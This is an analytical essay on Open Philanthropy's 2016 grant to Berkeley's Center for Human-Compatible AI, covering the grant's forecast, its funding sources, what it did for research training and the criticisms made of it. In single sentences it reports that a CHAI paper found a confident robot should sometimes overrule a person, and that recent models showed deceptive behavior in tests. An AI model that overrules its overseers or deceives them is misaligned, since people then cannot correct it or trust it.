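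Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million in grants across all causes in 2016, not counting another $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. CHAI's share was less than 6 percent. The Center for Health Security, a biosecurity grantee, received $16 million, nearly three times as much as CHAI.

If CHAI had failed completely, Open Philanthropy would have lost a small part of one year's giving. But the grant equaled most of what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016, so a badly chosen center could have affected the field for years.

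Open Philanthropy was also trying to give more money, which was its main goal for 2016. It had recommended less than $20 million in 2015, and in 2016 a team of roughly the same size recommended more than five times as much. Karnofsky considered the grants reasonably well investigated, but the pace may help explain why the CHAI write-up is so short.

### The forecast

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the organization's experiment with numerical predictions to early 2016. Staff wanted to bring out the guesses that were already influencing their decisions, and to check later how good those guesses had been. For CHAI, they recorded a 50 percent chance that, two years on, two things would both be true:

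- The center would be spending at least $2 million a year.
- At least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors would consider it to have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

Because the forecast required both, the staff must have thought each was at least 50 percent likely. If they gave a center with that much spending a 90 percent chance of a good reputation, they must have put the chance of the spending at about 56 percent. If they gave such a center an 80 percent chance of a good reputation, they must have put the chance of the spending at about 63 percent.

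With even spending, the founding grant supplied $1.11 million a year, so the center needed about $890,000 a year from other sources to meet the spending target. Open Philanthropy gave at least even odds that the center would find this money within two years. Those odds are hard to reconcile with its statement on the same page that it was "not aware of other potential funders" who would consider giving the center substantial support in the near future.

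Several things could reconcile the two. The NSF might have agreed to fund the center, new donors might have appeared once it existed, or Open Philanthropy might have added money itself. CHAI could also have spent the founding grant faster than planned. At $2 million a year, the grant would have lasted about two years and nine months. In that case the forecast could have come true without any new donors, but the center would have been close to running out of money.

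The reputation test was much easier to pass, because it required only one favorable opinion and Open Philanthropy had at least four technical advisors. If each advisor had an independent 50 percent chance of thinking well of CHAI's reputation, the chance that at least one would was 94 percent. The true figure would have been lower, because the advisors knew one another and read the same papers, so their opinions were not independent. But "reasonably good" is an easy standard for a group of established professors led by Russell to meet.

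The wording was ambiguous. Spending "at least $2 million a year" could refer to the previous twelve months or to the monthly rate in August 2018. The center's spending might or might not include research that its professors paid for with their own grants. And "the field" could mean AI safety, where Russell was already admired, or machine learning as a whole, where a good reputation would have been much stronger evidence that the plan was working.

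### Did it come true?

CHAI appears to have missed the spending target by about a year. It spent roughly $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. Spending was probably rising during 2018, so the annual rate in August may have been a little above that year's average, but it is unlikely to have reached $2 million, since CHAI spent only about that much in all of 2019. These figures are rounded and may exclude work that individual professors funded separately, so a broad enough definition of the center's spending could change the conclusion.

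Lack of money does not seem to have been the problem. In late 2018, CHAI had about two years of expenses in cash and promised grants. It budgeted around $3 million for 2019 but spent a third less, and it planned to spend about $2.15 million in 2020. Slow hiring is the most likely explanation, since the center got its first research scientist only in March 2018.

Russell's original estimates look optimistic. He had thought the center could use at least $1.5 million in its first year, but it spent slightly less than that in 2018, which began sixteen months after the launch. His estimate assumed full funding, and he might have hired faster if more money had been promised from the start. Still, the average of $1.11 million a year was closer to what CHAI could use early on than his figures implied. Money from a grant that met his full request might have sat unspent in the university's accounts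 for several years.

CHAI probably passed the reputation test. In December 2017, Dewey wrote in Open Philanthropy's suggestions for donors that *Inverse Reward Design*, one of the center's papers, had been selected for an oral presentation at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received more favorably. Dewey had worked on these grants as a program officer, so he wasn't an independent judge, but it would be surprising if none of the technical advisors agreed with him.

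The forecast would be correct only if the center passed both tests. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have said publicly whether the forecast came true. There is no score on its pages about the $200,000 supplement of 2019 and the much larger renewal of 2021.

A false result would be weak evidence about the quality of the forecast, because half of the things a good forecaster considers 50 percent likely should not happen. It would be even weaker evidence about the quality of the grant, because a center that trains good researchers on $1.45 million a year is better value than one that needs $2 million to do the same.

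### How Open Philanthropy scored its forecasts

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews Open Philanthropy's record of predictions and describes a system that had become routine by then. The staff member investigating a grant could add predictions to the internal write-up, and these went into a database after the grant was approved. When the grant came up for renewal, the investigator marked each prediction true, false or not assessed. If the grant was not renewed, the investigator was supposed to score the predictions once they came due.

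By March 2022 the database held 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 as true or false. If predictions are well calibrated, events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. Staff's predictions were fairly well calibrated, with the clearest exception being that events they had considered at least 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time.

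Prieto also reported a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy averaged 0.217, only modestly better than always saying 50 percent. Staff usually judged their own uncertainty well, but they were not very good at telling in advance which events would happen. Most of the forecasts had taken them seconds or minutes to make.

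Open Philanthropy's forecast for CHAI was 50 percent, so it would have scored 0.25 whatever happened to the center. The forecast was useful because it showed readers how unsure the funder was. Open Philanthropy said publicly that its largest AI grant of the year was as likely as not to fall short of a fairly modest standard after two years.

Prieto warned about two biases that apply here. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and might have unintentionally resolved unclear cases in their own favor. The scored predictions were not a random sample, since hundreds of overdue ones were waiting for a renewal. CHAI's forecast came due in August 2018, but the main renewal came in 2021, so an investigator who waited until then to score it would have had to establish what an advisor had thought of the center's reputation more than two years earlier.

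By 2022, the form for new predictions had instructions to give an exact date where possible, instead of a phrase like "in one year". The CHAI forecast had only "two years from now". It also gave a single probability for two different events, rather than a separate forecast for each, so a "false" in the database would not show whether the center had failed to grow or had failed to impress anyone.

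### How good was the public reasoning?

Outsiders could check some of the grant page's claims, at least in principle. Russell's other funding was on record, and the result of the NSF competition eventually was too. A large donation from another funder could have disproved the statement that none was in sight. The page was also franker than most grant announcements, which seldom give the odds that a grant will disappoint.

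Its biggest omission is a list of reservations. There is nothing on what might go wrong if Russell left, if the center hired slowly or if its research approach failed. Open Philanthropy knew how to write such a list, because its page on MIRI from the same period has one:

| | CHAI page | MIRI page |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of the research | None mentioned | Eight academics |
| Technical advisors | Mentioned without names | Four named |
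| Risks and reservations | None | A separate section |
| Reason for the amount | Not given | A separate section |
| Plans for follow-up | None | Reassessment after two years |
| Chance of success | 50% on a stated test | No number |

Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. Open Philanthropy said it wrote about MIRI at unusual length because people found MIRI's work hard to assess and other donors would want a frank opinion. Few people needed to be told who Russell was. Both grantees saw their pages before publication, so that review alone does not explain why the CHAI page lacks criticism. But the CHAI page contains no evidence that the staff had considered the obvious risks.

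The forecast also depended on advisors who are not named on the page. In September 2016, MIRI named four technical advisors: Chris Olah of Google Brain, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. None of them worked for Open Philanthropy, and they knew machine learning far better than its staff did. They were well placed to hear what other researchers said about CHAI.

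They were less independent than this makes them sound. Christiano was at the university that received the grant. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were the friends who had informed Karnofsky's forecast for transformative AI. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they had their own reasons to want academic work on the subject to succeed. They would not necessarily have praised a bad center, though, since they criticized MIRI, which shared their concerns.

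Open Philanthropy took more care over such ties in the MIRI review. It asked for recent papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest, since Christiano might have been involved in some older ones. If it had asked a panel of outside academics about CHAI in August 2018, as it had about MIRI's research, it would have learned much more about the center's reputation than it could from any one advisor.

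## How did other donors respond?

When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, it knew of nobody else who was likely to give CHAI substantial money soon. A grant of that size could change this, because few donors can judge an AI safety research plan for themselves, and some might treat a careful funder's decision as a recommendation. If that happened, new donors should have appeared within a few years, including some who were new to AI safety and some who mentioned Open Philanthropy when they explained their gifts.

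The grant could also have discouraged other donors. Someone with $20,000 to give might see that CHAI already had $5.5 million and decide that other groups needed the money more. Donors who already cared about AI safety would then have supported other organizations and left CHAI to Open Philanthropy. Unless they gave their reasons, the funding record would look much the same as if they had not been interested in CHAI.

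CHAI might also have come to depend on its first funder, hiring as many people as that funder would pay for while the funder's share of the budget stayed high year after year. This could have happened even if the grant attracted some new donors, as long as none of them could replace the first funder.

### The first reactions

The Future of Life Institute was the first to respond, publishing its congratulations on 31 August 2016, two days after the launch. Conn called the grant "generous" and listed the institute and DARPA among the center's other funders. Both had supported Russell before the founding grant, so it was not the reason they began funding his work.

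Inside Philanthropy, which covers charitable giving, was also favorable. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called the subject a good opening for private donors because it was risky and had little other funding. The article also predicted that high-profile funding for the subject would reduce the jokes about *The Terminator* and "help move it out of the margins". This is a version of the vouching effect that would benefit the whole subject rather than CHAI in particular.

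Other donors were putting large sums into AI that winter. In January 2017 Inside Philanthropy's *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* reported a new $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. The Omidyar Network and the investor Reid Hoffman had each put in $10 million, and the Knight Foundation $5 million. The lead institutions were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The law firm K&L Gates had also given Carnegie Mellon $10 million for ethics and computing.

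Open Philanthropy's grant probably did not deter these donors from funding Berkeley. The backers of the $27 million fund wanted lawyers, ethicists, social scientists and religious leaders to have a say in AI because they thought engineers should not decide everything. CHAI's founding team consisted of seven computer scientists and a psychologist. The donors were funding a different kind of work, so Dewey could still say in 2017 that few other funders had entered Open Philanthropy's area.

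### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Some of CHAI's later support went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit that provides services to university research groups. BERI dates from February 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Its early executive director, Andrew Critch, later became CHAI's first research scientist.

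BERI existed because donations can be hard to spend at a university. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often found it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI could hire a web developer or an event organizer for CHAI directly. Open Philanthropy's first grant for this work, in July 2017, also helped pay BERI's core staff.

The help soon went beyond administration. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy added $250,000 for machine learning engineers, after conversations with professors and students persuaded its staff that CHAI could make more progress with engineers' help. It later paid for a computing cluster with a part-time administrator. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a further grant for interns' stipends, software and computing. These grants made CHAI more productive but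 also made more of its work depend on the same funder.

In April 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the effective altruism movement's pooled funds for small donors, gave BERI its entire balance of $14,838.02. Other sources raised the total to $50,000. In December, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program.

Tallinn's gift was nearly as large as CHAI's founding grant, but most of the program's recipients over the next few months were other organizations. The largest grant, $800,000, helped the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, buy a venue. MIRI received $100,000. This is what one would expect if donors thought CHAI already had enough money, though Tallinn and BERI may simply have preferred the other groups.

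### CHAI's funding after 2016

CHAI itself seems to have received its first large gift from a donor other than Open Philanthropy in late 2020, more than four years after its launch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $779,000 from Tallinn for CHAI's general support and $247,000 for BERI. CHAI (2020) reported the first amount as $799,000 and said the second grant was for BERI's work with the center.

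Tallinn used an unusual procedure to choose these amounts. Six advisors each estimated how the value of giving an applicant another dollar would change as its grant grew. Tallinn and the other funders decided how far to defer to each advisor, a spreadsheet combined the answers, and the funders could adjust the result. The procedure favors applicants that excite at least one advisor. CHAI's grant was the largest on the list, so at least one advisor or funder probably thought the center could still use more money.

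Open Philanthropy renewed its support almost immediately afterward. Good Ventures dates the renewal to January 2021, about seven months before the founding grant was due to end. Open Philanthropy now lists the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, and it named Nick Beckstead as the investigator. That is $2.39 million a year, more than twice the founding grant's annual average and enough on its own to cover the $2.15 million CHAI had planned to spend in 2020.

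Tallinn gave again after the renewal. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $898,000 for Critch's work at CHAI. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) reported much smaller amounts from other donors, with $2,330 from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and $17,746 through CHAI's online donation page.

The following table shows the gifts since the founding grant with a published amount, including money for BERI's work with CHAI:

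| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $403,890 | BERI's staff and services for CHAI |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Engineers, through BERI |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $200,000 | Students and postdocs, over two years |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $705,000 | BERI's work with CHAI, over two years |
| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $779,000 | General support |
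| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $247,000 | BERI's work with CHAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| Spring 2021 | Founders Pledge | $2,330 | Not stated |
| Spring 2021 | Online donors | $17,746 | Not stated |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $898,000 | Andrew Critch's work at CHAI |
| Probably February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster, through BERI |
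| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Interns, over two years, through BERI |
| By June 2022 | EA Funds | Over $120,000 | Not stated |

The last row comes from *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. In June 2022, the entry also put Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million. Open Philanthropy's three grants to the university now total $17.7 million, so its April 2024 revision of the renewal probably added about $600,000.

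Open Philanthropy gave about $20.7 million, including the founding grant, and the other donors gave about $2.1 million. Open Philanthropy's share is therefore about 91 percent, or 88 percent without the founding grant. Counting all the money Russell already had from other sources in 2016 would lower the share to 83 percent. Tallinn gave more than 90 percent of the other donors' total.

This estimate leaves out professors' salaries and any research grants they won separately after 2016. It also leaves out general grants to BERI, such as $100,000 from Open Philanthropy, because BERI served other groups as well. Some of the amounts are recommendations, which can differ from what the donor paid. CHAI may also have received large gifts without announcing them. But even if other donors had given another $5 million, Open Philanthropy's share would still be about three-quarters.

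### What charity evaluators told donors

Donors who could not assess CHAI themselves could consult organizations that recommend charities. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* called the center one of the best options for people concerned about AI safety. Its first reason was that Open Philanthropy, its "research partner", recommended CHAI. It named Dewey as the expert it deferred to on the subject, and cited the founding grant page for its opinion of Russell. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made several unrelated grants to Founders Pledge.

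Founders Pledge repeated Open Philanthropy's comparison of Russell with other senior academics but dropped the qualifiers "appears to us" and "of whom we are aware". It also said CHAI had proved that assistance games lead to systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". That claim is too strong, because CHAI's own off-switch paper shows that a confident robot should sometimes overrule a fallible person.

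Founders Pledge did not explain how much more money CHAI needed. It estimated that an in-person workshop would cost about $1,000 per attendee, but gave no budget for the center and no estimate of what CHAI could do with further donations. This is a serious omission, because even an excellent organization may already have enough money, and a donor needs to know what an extra gift would achieve.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a share of their income, relied in turn on Founders Pledge. Its *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* explains that Giving What We Can used to recommend the center because Founders Pledge did, and cites Open Philanthropy's funding as another sign of cost-effectiveness. A donor who saw that all three organizations supported CHAI might have thought they had examined it independently, when much of the confidence came from Open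 Philanthropy.

Giving What We Can later removed CHAI from its recommended list because it had decided to rely only on evaluators it had investigated. According to an earlier version of its page, it had not yet investigated Founders Pledge. It had not found anything wrong with CHAI, and it still accepts donations for the center.

Donors could also find more independent advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a writer called Larks had reviewed AI safety organizations every year since 2016. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* compared this work to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies on behalf of investors. The reviews covered each organization's research, and the 2021 edition had a section on CHAI.

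CHAI's comfortable finances gave this kind of donor a reason to hesitate, especially after the 2021 renewal. A small donation would mostly have added to its reserves, unless CHAI was ready to hire more people or the donor wanted to make it less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

At least one donor has counted Open Philanthropy's support against a group. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, an essay on the same forum, reviewed 28 organizations and put CHAI among those its author would support only if he had "a lot more money", and perhaps only after funding groups working on other causes. As a rule of thumb, he preferred not to fund anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he distrusted its judgment on AI policy. He added in the comments that the rule had not affected his decisions, since he had looked at what each organization was doing.

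### Who funds CHAI now?

The renewal was due to end around January 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) does not appear to have announced another large grant to CHAI, but this is weak evidence that its support has stopped. The center spent its early money more slowly than planned and may have done so again. The university may have arranged an extension, or a new grant may not be public yet.

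CHAI publishes too little about its finances to show how other donors responded to the grant. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) describes the center as "supported by gifts from independent donors" but gives no names or amounts. In 2026 CHAI's website still listed that report, which covers the year to May 2023, as its latest.

CHAI appears to have other income. In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the National Science Foundation, which had turned down Russell's much larger application four years earlier. Students have also won outside support, such as the fellowship that CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) announced for one of its doctoral students. CHAI still asks the public for money, and its *Donate* page explains how to send a check to the UC Berkeley Foundation. None of these sources is known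 to be large enough to replace $2.39 million a year.

If Coefficient Giving has stopped supporting CHAI, lack of money was not the reason. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding as $400 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026. The average annual amount of CHAI's renewal grant is about 0.6 percent of the 2025 figure. By Karnofsky's count, the founding grant was about half of what the funder committed to AI risk in 2016.

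### Did the grant attract other money?

The founding grant probably attracted some money to CHAI, mainly because nobody could have given $779,000 to a center that did not exist. There is mixed evidence that donors also treated the grant as an endorsement. Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can openly relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion, but CHAI is known to have announced only one gift from Founders Pledge, of $2,330. Founders Pledge members may have given more privately.

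Tallinn is the most important of the other donors, and he did not need Open Philanthropy to interest him in AI safety. He was giving millions to the cause by 2017 but did not give CHAI a large sum until 2020. His second gift was for Critch, whom he may have wanted to support wherever Critch worked. If CHAI had never opened, Tallinn would probably have given most of this money to other AI safety groups, so his gifts did not necessarily increase the field's total funding.

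If the founding grant led to every gift from other donors in the table, it brought in about 37 cents for each dollar Open Philanthropy spent on it. That is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably much lower. Open Philanthropy's own later grants came to about $2.70 for each dollar of the founding grant, so the grant apparently influenced Open Philanthropy more than any other donor.

Over the same period, donors became far more interested in AI for reasons unconnected with CHAI. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* cited a count of about $583 million in AI-related donations between 2015 and early 2019, though much of that was not for safety. Russell described the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a turning point in public awareness. Growth has been especially fast since 2025. According to the bulletin, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to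 increase its AI safety giving from $60 million to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation expected to go from nothing to $250 million.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next increase in AI safety funding to stock market listings that AI companies were still planning in September 2026. The $5.5 million grant to Berkeley in 2016 can explain very little of either.

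CHAI does not seem to have benefited much from the growth. FAR.AI, a research organization that CHAI graduate Adam Gleave co-founded and leads, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is more than CHAI is known to have received in total since 2016. Coefficient Giving was one of FAR.AI's main supporters, along with Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its funding does not generally keep other donors away.

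The case that the founding grant discouraged other donors is therefore weak. There were few donors to discourage in 2016, and Tallinn gave to CHAI even after Open Philanthropy's much larger renewal. There is much stronger evidence that CHAI depended on Open Philanthropy, which supplied roughly nine-tenths of its known funding. No other known donor gave enough to keep the center at its 2020 size for even one year.

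## What did the grant change in machine-learning academia?

When Berkeley announced CHAI in August 2016, Russell presented value alignment as an engineering problem and dismissed the evil, conscious robots of science fiction. He gave the example of a household robot told to clean the bath, which might use a white dress because nobody had explained that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. He traced the problem to how engineers set objectives in AI, robotics, control theory and operations research. Researchers in those fields could see that eight established professors had already taken it up.

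The Guardian made the same point the next day in an article by Olivia Solon with "Forget Evil AI" in its headline. CHAI's *News* also lists a June TechRepublic article about stopping robots from cooking cats. It appeared nearly three months before the center opened, so journalists were interested in this kind of example before the grant.

No prominent academic seems to have attacked the center when it opened, but this is weak evidence of approval, since professors seldom object in public when a colleague wins a grant. Skeptics instead criticized the general idea that AI systems might turn on humanity. Earlier in 2016, as the White House began a series of workshops on AI, a guest commentary in GeekWire called that idea far-fetched and argued that such fears distracted from a more imminent threat, mass unemployment. Etzioni published his survey of AI experts a few weeks after the launch.

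Russell had tried to answer the skeptics in advance. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that the skeptics about AI were wrong.

### How CHAI trained researchers

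Four years after the launch, *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) listed nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, a staff of five, and around 30 graduate students and postdocs, roughly 25 of whom were PhD students. In an average year, the founding grant could have paid for about 15 students if it had paid for nothing else, so other funders must have supported many of them. One student, for instance, had a Hertz Foundation fellowship. The headcount is therefore better evidence of how many students CHAI reached than of how many the grant paid for.

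Berkeley's AI admissions committee, which included several CHAI professors, noticed that more applicants were mentioning the center. In fall 2020 a record six new PhD students joined to work with Russell and Dragan. The committee gave no figures for the increase in mentions, and applicants had an obvious reason to mention a center they hoped to join.

Students attended two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and supervised interns. They could also take or help teach special courses. Critch and Russell taught one in 2018 on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, and in 2020 Russell taught another with two philosophers and an economist. But Russell and Dragan had taught a course called "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, before the grant. Its students included Jaime Fernández Fisac, who later became a professor at Princeton.

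The students valued the informal side of CHAI more than the courses. They mentored one another and worked in the same building as the rest of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), one of the largest academic groups in the field. This supports Open Philanthropy's decision to put a center inside a leading department, since a separate nonprofit would have struggled to offer the same daily contact with mainstream researchers.

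CHAI's annual workshop grew quickly:

| Year | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 |
| 2018 | 50 |
| 2019 | 90 |
| 2020 (online) | 150 |
| 2021 (online) | Over 150 |
| 2026 | About 250 invited |

The organizers chose participants whom earlier participants had recommended. Most already had a strong interest in reducing existential risk, though some newcomers joined each year. The growth therefore shows that the community became larger and better connected, but it is unclear how many people the workshop brought into it. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop. If all 150 answered, that would be about 75 people, which is impressive for an online meeting. But the participants were sympathetic and were judging themselves, and Russell did not report how many replied or what they changed.

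The Alignment Newsletter probably reached more people than the workshop. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student, started it as a series of emails inside CHAI to summarize new research on AI alignment each week. Timelines dates its public announcement to 9 April 2018. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 email subscribers, a Mandarin edition and a team of 12, who had summarized almost 1,500 papers. A student with no safety researcher nearby could use it to find out what people were working on. The newsletter cost very little, and it came close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped a center would do for newcomers.

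CHAI also tried to reach researchers outside the "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. Its members sent most of their papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because they wanted their approach to become normal in AI. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. He later reported another 32 by student researchers in the year to April 2023.

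These totals overstate the amount of safety research. CHAI's publication lists include general work on reinforcement learning and one of Halpern's papers on how the computers in a network can elect a leader. In 2017, Open Philanthropy worried about academics who relabeled their existing work as safety. CHAI's professors were not necessarily doing that, but counting all their papers as safety research would also exaggerate the field's growth.

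CHAI's ideas also entered the mainstream through the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, which explains the danger of giving machines fixed objectives and includes most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. Most students outside Berkeley who have met CHAI's ideas probably did so through this textbook. Russell would surely have revised it without the grant, but he would have had fewer results to include.

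### Where the students went

In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* listed 15 former PhD students with their later posts:

| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Companies | 7 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
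| Nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |

The list is incomplete and partly out of date. It leaves out Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Hadfield-Menell's biography still has him starting at MIT in the future. But at least eight of the 15 took posts that are plainly about AI safety: the five at nonprofits, Shah, Toyer and Hadfield-Menell. (METR tests what AI models can do, and MATS trains new safety researchers.)

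Only three of the 15 became professors, which might disappoint a funder that wanted an academic field, though one professor can train many students. Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in 2013 and was the lead author of the first papers on assistance games and the off-switch game. Russell and his staff believed he was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI. If so, working on the subject no longer ruled out an academic career by about 2020. One of his students, Stephen Casper, co-authored the *International AI Safety Report* and leads a research group at MATS, according to *Speakers and panelists*, a set of biographies from 2025.

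Shah began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, or getting computers to write programs. He moved to CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He then joined DeepMind, where he works on the technical safety of very capable AI.

Gleave arrived in 2017 and finished his doctorate about five years later. He now runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that holds workshops for leading machine learning researchers. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* describes one in December 2025, timed for the two days before NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Earlier workshops were in Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and the San Francisco area. FAR.AI took on part of the job that Open Philanthropy had wanted a university center to do.

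Dragan was an assistant professor when CHAI opened, and CHAI now lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley. She co-advised Hadfield-Menell and Chan and worked closely with Fisac and Sadigh. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy gave reasons for confidence only in Russell, but Dragan may have contributed as much to training students as anyone at the center.

### The same approach at other universities

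Open Philanthropy funded other academics before seeing results from Berkeley. Its next large academic grant was $2.4 million for Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a little over two-fifths of what CHAI received. Karnofsky described both grants as a way to create "more spaces" for technical safety research in universities.

The Montreal grant helped make up for the shortage of deep learning researchers among the winners of the Future of Life Institute's competition. Open Philanthropy was paying Bengio's established institute to take up a new subject, and in 2017 it was still hoping to interest students who would arrive that fall. This was cheaper than building a center but riskier in one respect, because the group had plenty of other things to work on.

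Open Philanthropy offered some other professors smaller planning grants, which paid for time to work out a project together. Dewey said the problems his team cared about were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate, so staff preferred to talk at length with professors and students before settling on the research. The team's two priorities were reward learning, in which a machine works out what people want by interacting with them, and reliability, meaning that a system keeps working properly in situations unlike its training.

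Dewey was especially hopeful about fellowships for PhD students. An ordinary research grant pays for part of a professor's time and for several students, who usually work on the professor's project, while a fellowship goes to the student, who is freer to choose a topic. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from people who started early and could explore. Fellowships were also a hedge against CHAI's dependence on Russell, since fellows could work on safety in departments that had nobody like him. Open Philanthropy later supported young researchers after the doctorate too. According to CHAI's biography of Milli, an early-career grant paid for her postdoc.

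By mid-2017 Dewey reported that it had been "easier than expected" to find common ground with AI researchers. At a workshop for current and possible grantees, the academics had quickly begun exploring ideas about alignment. The researchers he had met still disagreed about how hard the problem was. Some thought engineers would solve it while making AI useful, others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most were somewhere in between.

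The ease is encouraging, but Dewey also noted that the workshop's participants were exploring ideas closely related to their earlier work. That could mean that machine-learning researchers already had most of the skills that safety research needed, as he believed, or that professors were describing their usual work in a funder's preferred terms. One would need to see what they published over the following years to tell which. In his review of 2016, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy could not yet point to any tangible impact from its AI grants.

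### Did the money steer research the wrong way?

Some critics thought this kind of funding had changed AI research far too much. The best-known attack was *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), published in Wired on 30 November 2022, weeks after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange had embarrassed the effective altruism movement. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, argued that the movement was "driving the research agenda" in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

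In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post described wealthy donors recruiting university students to put the fight against rogue AI ahead of other threats. Her article, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, available from the Anchorage Daily News, reported that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a pipeline of talent. If that figure includes the money for CHAI, the center accounted for only about 4 percent of it.

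An Open Philanthropy employee answered in a forum discussion, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. The employee thanked Tiku for letting the organization respond to several points before publication, and said it was very excited by the work of the student groups it had funded. The employee argued that AI and other new technologies might threaten billions of lives, so students' interest was encouraging. This defends the cause but doesn't address whether a single donor should have so much influence over what students work on.

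Gebru was right that the money had influence. Dewey had openly described choosing projects where professors' interests overlapped with the funder's, and a professor with students to pay has good reason to shift their research toward those shared interests. Government agencies and companies also steer research, but there are many of them and they want different things. Open Philanthropy had few rivals in funding academic AI safety for years. If its staff were wrong about which problems mattered, nobody else could fund the alternatives on the same scale.

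However, CHAI is a poor example of money diverted to purely speculative risks. Russell wrote in 2020 that the center's work was "crucial now, not just in some future", and pointed to social media systems that choose what billions of people see in order to maximize engagement. The center later hired a senior scientist, Jonathan Stray, to work on such systems, and he helped write a US Supreme Court brief about them. Milli studied the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. The risk of losing control of AI has also become less speculative since 2016, because researchers have found deceptive behavior in tests of some recent models.

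CHAI may also not have drawn many people away from the problems that Gebru wanted them to study. Shah came from programming languages, and Fisac and Sadigh came from robotics and control. Without CHAI, they might have spent those years making slight improvements to robots or programming tools.

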